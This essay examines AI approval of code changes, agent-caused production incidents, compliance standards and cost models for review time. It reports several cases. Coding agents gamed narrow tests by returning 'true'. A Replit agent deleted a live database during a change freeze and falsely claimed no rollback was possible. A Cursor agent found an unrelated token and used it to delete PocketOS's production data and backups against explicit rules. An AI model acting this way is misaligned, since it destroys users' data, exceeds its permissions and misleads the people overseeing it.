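Smaller companies report similar gains in speed. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) reports that the median time to a first approval at Ona, which sells the tool it used, fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Customer.io reports a median of 33 minutes for AI-approved changes, compared with 3.5 hours for changes before it had the system. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that merges at Assembled reached 2.4 times their level before coding agents. Large pull requests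 there rose to 3.5 times their earlier level, although the AI reviewer generally didn't approve them. This suggests that reviewers used the time they saved on small changes to read large ones.

There is less evidence on quality. Stark gives no defect figures. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes, but with a sample that small, the true revert rate could be as high as 3%. Intercom has since extended automatic approval to 19% of its pull requests. The company that He and colleagues studied also adopted automatic approval, and it may be Intercom, because its business and output target closely match Intercom's.

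Intercom also found that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures are split by who wrote the code, not by how it was approved. More than 93% of Intercom's pull requests come from agents, and the few that people still write may well be the hardest or most urgent.

At Rewind, which sells backup software, an AI reviewer approves about 40% of pull requests. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) reports no reverts or incidents among them, but the figures cover only one trial week and one live week. Many of the changes were also one-line updates to internal libraries that Rewind had already tested.

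North's main lesson is that a change's risk has little to do with its size. A twelve-line database change can lock a table of 50 million rows and take the service down, while 3,000 lines of automatically generated code may be harmless. Ona sends any change of 1,000 lines or more to a person, and Intercom's reviewer refuses large ones. Such limits keep out changes too large for anyone to check properly, but they don't stop short, dangerous ones.

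Rewind and Ona separate approval from merging. At Ona, a person always merges. The average developer there now merges 96 pull requests a month, or between four and five every working day, so they may read little of each one before merging it.

Merging without a reviewer is also common in public projects. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests written by agents in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The study didn't count authors as reviewers of their own pull requests, so the person who set the task may still have read the code.

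### StrongDM's software factory

All of these companies still require a person to approve their riskier changes, but one team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, has no human review. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says that people must not write or review code in what he calls a software factory.

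The people write specifications and scenarios. A scenario describes something a user wants to do, from start to finish. Agents write the code, run it and revise it until the results are good enough. Ordinary tests weren't enough, because the agents learned to pass narrow ones by returning "true" for any input. The team therefore often keeps its scenarios outside the code, where agents can't rewrite them to match a faulty program.

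Another model judges the results. The team measures satisfaction, the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. This suits software whose output varies from run to run, but an average can hide a serious failure. If 980 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the other 20 might just load pages slowly, or they might give a dismissed employee access to the payroll.

StrongDM's software depends on services such as Okta, which handles sign-in, and the messaging program Slack. Agents built working imitations of these and four others so that the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without usage limits and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Willison, who saw the system in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked from the services' public documentation. The team also checked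 the imitations against popular programs written to connect to the real services.

Testing with simulated users could be very good at finding rare bugs. At 5,000 runs an hour, a fault that affects one run in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing within 60 hours. The shop's rollout at 1% exposure would take 30 days to reach the same chance. But the simulated users have to do what real users do, and the judging model has to detect the fault. If Okta's documentation is wrong about suspended accounts, the imitation of Okta may contain the same error, and the tests would then pass.

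Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same class of technology both writes and judges the code, so the judge may miss the same things as the writer. The concern is fair because AI reviewers' misses do overlap. The scenarios give some protection because people choose them and bring their own assumptions, but if no scenario covers a fault, nothing else checks for it before release.

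StrongDM has released some of what the factory produced. StrongDM's *Products* lists a store for agents' conversation records, an identity service and a coding agent called Attractor. The store has about 32,000 lines of code, according to Willison. The team published Attractor as three specification documents for other people's agents to build from. This shows that three people can produce substantial software without reading the code. McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores or counts of defects, security flaws or outages, so it doesn't show how well the software works for customers.

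The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer. At $100 an hour, $1,000 would pay for ten hours of human review, though the AI spending also covers writing and testing the code.

### Agents with the keys to production

The best-known failures didn't involve a bug in a merged change. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the apps people build on it. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data.

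The agent ran a command on the database, so reading the app's code would not have helped. The fault was that an agent doing development work could write to live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on a test copy of the system when it found that a credential didn't match. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent searched for another access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both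 the live database and the backups Crane relied on.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data a few days later, apparently in full.

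Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know that it could delete data. He also writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far too much power.

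Railway already delayed deletions made on its website for 48 hours, but deletions sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs. The delay is a better protection than instructions to the agent, which ran a destructive command even though PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own instructions both prohibited such commands.

Crane relies heavily on a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. But a model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what caused the deletion. Either way, a token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, while a code reviewer could not have.

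### Amazon and the disputed outages

Amazon's cases are harder to judge because the company disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers let the agent act "without intervention" and that there were two such outages, both small but "entirely foreseeable".

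Amazon blames a misconfigured role, which gave an engineer broader permissions than intended, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also calls the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. These accounts of the December outage are compatible, because an agent can do more damage when the engineer running it has too much access. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, so it evidently thought a second person would help. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* says that Amazon's own Kiro users hadn't always had colleagues check its output.

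The larger dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before staff met to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site.

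The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

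Amazon also says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* makes the same point, noting that the tool read outdated documents and an engineer acted on its output. But Amazon could be right that AI-written code wasn't to blame. Somebody may have deleted the line from the document because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

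Review by a senior engineer might well have helped, since someone who knew the system could have recognised that the advice was out of date. But Amazon also says its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. A limit on how many machines one change can reach would have reduced the damage even if the reviewer had missed the error.

### What the rules require

No general law requires a person to read every change, but someone is still responsible for the result. Stanford Law School's article points out that if unread code in a security product fails, it isn't clear whether the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product is liable. Software contracts still disclaim responsibility in much the same words as when people wrote and reviewed the code. Customers who learn that agents wrote and tested a product also have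 no accepted standard for judging whether that process was adequate.

Formal standards mostly require a controlled process. Many software companies give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses their controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criterion on changes, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, test, document and approve them. It doesn't require the approver to be a person or to read the code. But auditors check whether a company follows the controls it has described. If a company's policy is that a colleague approves every change, it has to rewrite the policy before letting a model do so.

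The companies that approve changes automatically interpret this differently. Vercel argues that a written risk assessment for every change gives auditors more to examine than a click on "approve" did. Intercom says it consulted its auditors, Schellman, before it expanded the system. Ona treats a person merging a change as the approval that SOC 2 needs. North is stricter about separating duties, so at Rewind a person must merge anything a bot wrote, and the AI reviewer can never be the sole approver of changes to authentication, secrets or encryption. Meta excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting, from RADAR.

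The card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. Version 4.0.1 requires companies to review custom software for security flaws before release, either manually or with automated tools. A manual reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the code's author, and management must approve the result. A separate rule requires authorised parties to approve each change to systems in production, which seems to imply that a person is involved somewhere in the process. These rules would cover the shop's payment page, but they might not cover its discount function if that runs separately from anything that handles card numbers.

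For medical software, the international standard IEC 62304 sets requirements according to the harm a failure could cause. Class A software can't injure anyone, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could cause death or serious injury. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must verify each unit of the software and record the results. The manufacturer chooses the method, so code review is optional. The manufacturer may change released software only in response to an approved request. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends independent evaluation, especially where the risk is high, because it is extremely difficult for developers to validate their own work.

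Aviation has the strictest rules. Under DO-178C, the standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts for aircraft software, developers must check source code against detailed written requirements. For the two most critical levels of software, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the check must be independent, meaning that someone other than the developer does it or a tool does equivalent work. If nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer must first qualify the tool by producing evidence that it works reliably. A language model can give different verdicts on the same change, so it would be very hard to qualify one to approve flight-control code on its own.

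## How much review is worth its delay?

Few of these rules specify how long a review should take, so most teams decide for themselves. Review is worth continuing as long as another minute prevents more loss than it costs. For the shop's new discount function, that could mean reading the code for an hour and a half or not at all, depending mainly on what a missed defect would cost.

### Borrowing a model from software testing

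Researchers have long studied the similar question of how long to test a program before releasing it. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Okumoto and Goel (1980) with being the first to weigh the costs and benefits. In models of this kind, testing finds many faults at first and fewer later, because fewer remain. Fixing a fault costs more once customers are using the program, but each extra day of testing also costs money. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, say a company can add the cost of a late release to the daily cost of testing.

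The same reasoning works for a single change under review. It needs four quantities:

- N, the average number of defects in a change of this kind
- b, the rate at which a reviewer finds each defect, per hour of reading
- L, the average loss from a defect that escapes
- c, the cost of an hour of review, including the cost of delaying the change by an hour

If b stays constant, the chance that a defect is still there after t hours is e^(−bt). The expected total cost is then

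cost = ct + NLe^(−bt)

The first term rises by c for every hour of review. The second falls at a rate of bNLe^(−bt) an hour, which is fastest at the start. The total is lowest when the two rates are equal, at

t = ln(bNL/c) / b

The reviewer initially prevents losses at a rate of bNL an hour. If that rate is no more than c, even the first minute of review costs more than it saves, and the shop should skip the review.

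### The discount function with and without a flag

The following numbers are invented. Suppose ten changes like the discount function contain three defects between them, so N is 0.3. Let b be 1.5, which means an hour of reading finds about 78% of defects. Let c be $200, half for the reviewer's time and half for the delay.

If an escaped defect costs $4,000, bNL is $1,800 an hour, or nine times c, and the best review length is ln(9)/1.5 hours, about 88 minutes. If an escaped defect costs $400, bNL is $180 an hour, which is less than c, so no review is worthwhile.

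Now suppose the shop puts the function behind a flag, and the gradual rollout catches 70% of escaped defects at 5% of their usual cost. The average loss becomes

L = 0.3 × $4,000 + 0.7 × 0.05 × $4,000 = $1,340

and the best review falls to about 44 minutes.

| Average loss per escaped defect | Best review | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with the best review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 88 minutes | $1,200 | $426 |
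| $1,340 (the same defects, with a flag) | 44 minutes | $402 | $280 |
| $400 | none | $120 | $120 |

A flag alone works about as well here as review alone, and using both works better than either. So the flag reduces the need for review but doesn't remove it.

The 70% is an average over all kinds of defects, and a rollout would catch hardly any defects as rare as the double rounding. The average loss from those rare defects stays close to $4,000, so the flag is no reason to review less. A team that worries mostly about subtle bugs should therefore shorten its reviews much less than the table suggests.

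### Reading time and waiting time

The formula includes the cost of delay only while somebody is reading. The wait for a reviewer costs the same however long the reading takes, so it doesn't affect the best length of a review, but it can determine whether a review is worth having at all. In the example, review saves $774 without the flag and only about $120 with it. If the wait costs the shop $150, the unflagged change should still be reviewed, but the flagged one should be released without review.

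The shop could also release the change first and review it afterwards. The double rounding misprices about ten orders a day at full exposure, so a reviewer who finds it the next morning still prevents nearly all of the loss, and no customer has to wait for the new offers. This doesn't work for code that could delete or leak data, because the whole loss may occur in the first minute.

The model also assumes that a reviewer with enough time would find every defect. If 40% of defects can't be seen in the diff, N in the formula for the best review time should count only the other 60%. The best time for the unflagged function then falls from 88 minutes to 67, and the invisible defects cost an average of $480 however long the review lasts. To reduce that $480, the shop needs a different kind of check, such as pricing past orders with both functions.

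Testing models have similar weaknesses. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes that Goel and Okumoto's model assumes, among other things, that each fault has a constant detection rate and that repairs are instant and perfect. Reviewers find the easy defects first and then get tired, so the last part of an 88-minute review is probably worth less than the formula implies. Fixes can also introduce new defects.

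### Why a busy queue costs so much

While a reviewer reads one change, others wait. Suppose the shop's reviewers can handle ten changes a day between them. The simplest queueing model treats them as a single reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival. It assumes that changes arrive independently and at random, that review times vary widely and at random around their average (an exponential distribution), and that nobody withdraws a change. The average time from submission to the end of the review is then

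time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Changes arriving per day | Average number waiting or in review | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | half a day |
| 9 | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 days |
| 10 or more | keeps growing | never settles |

At eight arrivals a day, a new change finds an average of four ahead of it. Each of the five takes a tenth of a day to review, so the new change is done in half a day on average. At 9.5 arrivals a day, only 19% more, it finds an average of 19 ahead of it and takes two days. Even when arrivals exactly match capacity, the queue doesn't settle at a stable length, because reviewers can't save idle time from quiet days for busy ones.

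The two-day average depends on the formula's assumptions. If every review took the same time, the average at 9.5 arrivals would be about one day. But coding agents can submit many changes at once, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts.

Authors see only their own wait, which is a small part of the total delay they cause by adding a change to a busy queue. In this model, the average number of changes in the system is arrivals / (capacity − arrivals). The slope of that formula, capacity / (capacity − arrivals)², gives the total delay from one more change. At eight arrivals a day, one more change adds 2.5 days of delay, half a day for itself and two days for other changes. At 9.5 arrivals a day, it adds 40 days, 38 of them for other changes.

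The best argument for letting some low-risk changes skip review is that the others get through faster. If the shop approves 1.5 of its 9.5 daily changes automatically, the average time for the remaining eight falls from two days to half a day. Longer reviews increase delays because fewer fit in a day. If the shop can do at most ten 44-minute reviews a day, it can do only five 88-minute ones, so it may not be able to give every change the review that would be best for that change alone.

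Some public projects already receive more pull requests than they can review. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's blog post, reports that an AI project called OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests. The post argues that such a project must limit submissions or discard some, and describes another project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. Long queues also create work, because the shared code changes and old pull requests no longer fit it. Companies can't easily turn away their own developers' work, so they are more likely to shorten or skip reviews, as the company that set out to double its output did.

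### Where the next hour prevents the most loss

When reviewers don't have time to give every change its best review, the shop has to choose how to divide their time. The next minute spent on a change prevents losses at a rate of bNLe^(−bt) an hour. Moving a minute from a change with a lower rate to one with a higher rate reduces the total loss, and the shop can keep doing this until the rate is the same for every change under review. Changes whose starting rate, bNL, is below that common rate are not reviewed.

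Suppose the shop has two hours of reviewer time for these three changes, again with invented numbers:

| Change | N | L | b | bNL per hour | Best share of the two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | 0.1 | $40,000 | 1 | $4,000 | 91 minutes |
| Discount function | 0.3 | $4,000 | 1.5 | $1,800 | 29 minutes |
| Page layout | 0.5 | $100 | 2 | $100 | none |

This division prevents about $3,740 of expected losses, compared with $2,740 if each change gets 40 minutes. A reviewer who wanted to find as many bugs as possible would start with the layout change, because it has the most defects and they are the easiest to find. After the two hours, further review of either of the other changes would still prevent about $875 of expected losses an hour. An hour of review costs less than a quarter of that, so the shop should look for more reviewer time.

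The formula includes b because reviewing a dangerous change achieves little if the reviewer can't follow it. In that case, it may be better to split up the change or wait for a colleague who knows the files.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applied similar reasoning to security updates in June 2026. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the agency now ranks flaws in federal systems by whether the system is connected to the internet, whether attackers are already known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade publication iThome, reports that they have 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade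 to fix the rest.

CISA found that 1% of one agency's flaws would need fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If code changes follow a similar pattern, a few of them carry most of the risk, and reviewers lose little by skipping the majority. But one agency is a small sample, and its flaws were already known, whereas the defects in unreviewed changes have yet to be found.

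### When waiting is itself dangerous

An hour's delay costs the shop little for most changes, but far more for a fix to a payment page through which attackers are already stealing card numbers. If the attack costs $1,000 an hour and the other numbers are the same as for the unflagged discount function, c rises from $200 to $1,200 and the best review time falls from 88 minutes to 16. Once the attack costs $1,600 an hour, the shop should deploy the fix unread and review it afterwards.

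A bad fix can be worse than the attack, though. If a defect in the fix would take down the whole checkout and cost $40,000, and the attack costs $1,000 an hour, the best review length is 108 minutes. Turning off the payment page while somebody reads the fix avoids part of this choice. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that CISA's directive lets agencies fix a vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet within the three days. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Issues ‘Code Red’ After Global Outage Exposes Software Security Weaknesses* reports that Cisco and OpenAI have released a free tool that shields vulnerable systems while people test the permanent fix.

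Companies that install other people's security updates face the same tradeoff. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised installing a patch as soon as

chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of the break-in

The left side falls over time as other users discover bad patches, and the right side rises as more attackers learn of the flaw. Of the 112 patches they studied, suppliers had revised or withdrawn 20, and half of those problems took more than 17 days to discover. They suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days. In a footnote, they admitted that this would work much less well if everyone did it, because someone has to install the patches first to discover the bad ones.

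Attackers have become much faster since then. In 2018, the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch's release, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security company Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch's release. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could lower this average considerably, so many attacks may still follow the patch.

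In July 2026, Microsoft advised customers to delay Windows updates by less than three days, warning that a couple of weeks gives attackers who use AI ample time to exploit known flaws (Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI* (2026)). In 2023, when the security firm Tenable criticised Microsoft for taking months to fix a flaw in one of its cloud products, the company replied that "moving too quickly" could disrupt customers more than the flaw itself, according to ITPro's *Microsoft defends “negligent” security approach that prolonged vulnerability fix for five months*. Both positions are reasonable if attacks have become faster while the danger of a bad fix has stayed about the same.

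Microsoft aims to deploy urgent security fixes to its own services safely worldwide within one hour of detection. Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* quotes an executive as saying of this target, "Needless to say, we aren't here yet." A recent urgent production fix had taken five to six days to reach every part of the service, but it may not have been related to security, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

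Reducing human review would do little to shorten a release from five days to one hour. Even a two-hour review takes less than 2% of those 120 hours, so most of the saving has to come from queues and deployment. But within a one-hour limit, a 16-minute review takes more than a quarter of the time, which leaves very little for the rollout to reveal a fault. At 1% exposure, even a full hour of the shop's orders would reliably reveal only faults that affect at least one order in about 140. A team that wants to deploy safely in an hour therefore needs to prepare its tests, a way to undo the fix and a list of available reviewers before the emergency.

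Even a three-day deadline may be hard to meet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can do it today. The number of fixes is also growing. Nearly 17,500 new flaws were reported worldwide in October 2026, a record according to ChannelNews. If teams call every fix urgent, urgent fixes will have to wait in a queue too.

### When nobody knows N, b or L

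A team doesn't know N, b or L for the change in front of it, but rough guesses of N and L are often good enough because the best review time depends on their logarithms. Doubling L adds only 28 minutes to the review of the discount function. If the shop guesses a loss of $2,000 when the true loss is $4,000, it reviews the code for 60 minutes instead of 88, and its expected cost rises from $426 to $467. A guess of $400 is much worse, because the shop then skips the review and its expected cost is $1,200.

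The effect of a mistake about b is harder to predict. If the reviewer finds defects at a third of the assumed rate (b = 0.5), the best review of the unflagged function lengthens to 132 minutes. If b is 0.2, it shortens to 55 minutes, and below about 0.17 the review isn't worth starting. So a reviewer who doesn't know the code may need either much more time or a different task.

For large pieces of work, the reviewer can do without a guess at N. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule for testers that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. In the notation used here, the tester stops once the number of bugs found so far is no more than

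c(e^(bt) − 1) / (bL)

Under the rule, a tester who has found many bugs should continue longer, since many more probably remain. In a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, where finding one before release saved a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, testing stopped after 82 days. The tester had found 989 bugs by then and, by design, left about 261 for users to discover. But the rule depends on there being many bugs. A reviewer who has just opened a 24-line change has found none, and would stop immediately under the rule.

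A more serious objection is that a few escaped defects cause most of the damage. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 escaped defects cost $400 each and the other one costs $3.6 million. The average is then about $4,000, which justifies 88 minutes of review. But if the shop has had 100 escaped defects, there is a 90% chance that none of them was the expensive kind. The average loss in its records would then be $400, and review would seem to be a waste of time.

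Microsoft may have made this kind of mistake by relying too heavily on a record of small losses to judge how large a loss could be. After the November 2026 outage, one of its executives said the affected component had had "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures".

Averaging also assumes that the shop could spread any loss over many good years, even one that would bankrupt it. Unless limits on what the code can do rule out such a loss, the team should base L on the worst plausible outcome and its likelihood, even if that outcome has never happened. Both are guesses, but leaving them out assumes that the likelihood is zero.

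### Counting defects that nobody has found

Escaped defects can take years to be found. Huang and Lyu use records from a command-and-control system of about 21,700 instructions. Its programmers removed 136 faults in 21 weeks of testing, but the total had reached 188 after three and a half years, so at least 28% of the faults had escaped the original testing. There are three ways to estimate the number of escaped defects sooner.

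A shop can estimate how many defects its reviewers miss by adding known defects to changes that are waiting for review and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real ones. If the real defects are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewers found about 60% of the real defects too, so there were about 15 and the reviewers missed about 6. If the reviewers read for an hour each, b is −ln(1 − 0.6), or about 0.9.

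With only 20 planted defects, the true share that reviewers find could easily be from 39% to 78%, which would put the number of real defects between 12 and 23. Choosing realistic defects to plant is a larger problem. Mutation testing tools can produce defects with little effort, but a swapped `>` is much easier to spot than a misunderstanding of what marketing wanted. The team also needs a reliable way to remove the planted defects before merging the code, or they will cause the kind of losses the exercise was meant to measure.

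**Capture-recapture.** Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In code review, two people read the same change without seeing each other's comments. Suppose the first finds 10 defects, the second finds 8, and 5 are on both lists. The second reader found half of the defects that the first had found. If that reader finds half of all defects, the total is 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16. The general formula is

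total ≈ first reader's count × second reader's count / number on both lists

The two readers found 13 different defects between them, so about 3 remain.

This assumes that every defect is equally easy to find, which is badly wrong for subtle bugs. Suppose a change has ten easy defects, which each reader has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reader finds 10 defects, 8.2 of which the other also finds, so together they find 11.8. The formula estimates a total of 12.2, which would leave almost none unfound, but on average 8.2 of the 20 remain, and nearly all of them are hard. So when two reviewers' lists agree closely, the reviewers may have found the same easy bugs. Pairing a person with an AI reviewer should help, because their misses seem to overlap only partly, but the estimate will probably still be too low.

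In a **random audit**, the shop picks some of its merged changes at random, reviewed or not, and has someone inspect them slowly. Suppose it merges 1,000 changes a month and audits 50, and the auditors find a defect in 3 of them. That suggests about 60 defective changes in the month, or 100 if the auditors catch only 60% of defective changes. One month's audit is too small to rely on, since 3 in 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. After six months and 300 audits, the estimate becomes useful.

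Authors shouldn't choose which changes are audited, the way they chose which ones were reviewed in Vercel's experiment. The shop can audit a larger share of its payment changes, as long as it picks them randomly and corrects for the higher audit rate when it calculates the total. It can also have a human review a few randomly chosen changes that qualify for automatic approval. Comparing later audits of these changes with audits of the automatically approved ones would show what the review prevented, which none of the companies that skip review have yet measured.

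At two hours each, 50 audits take 100 hours a month, which is a lot for a small shop. But the auditors can work when the review queue is short, because nobody is waiting for their answer. They can also record how much each defect could have cost, not only what it has cost so far. If an auditor finds a function that could have refunded every customer twice but never ran, the shop learns something about its rare, very large losses without suffering one.
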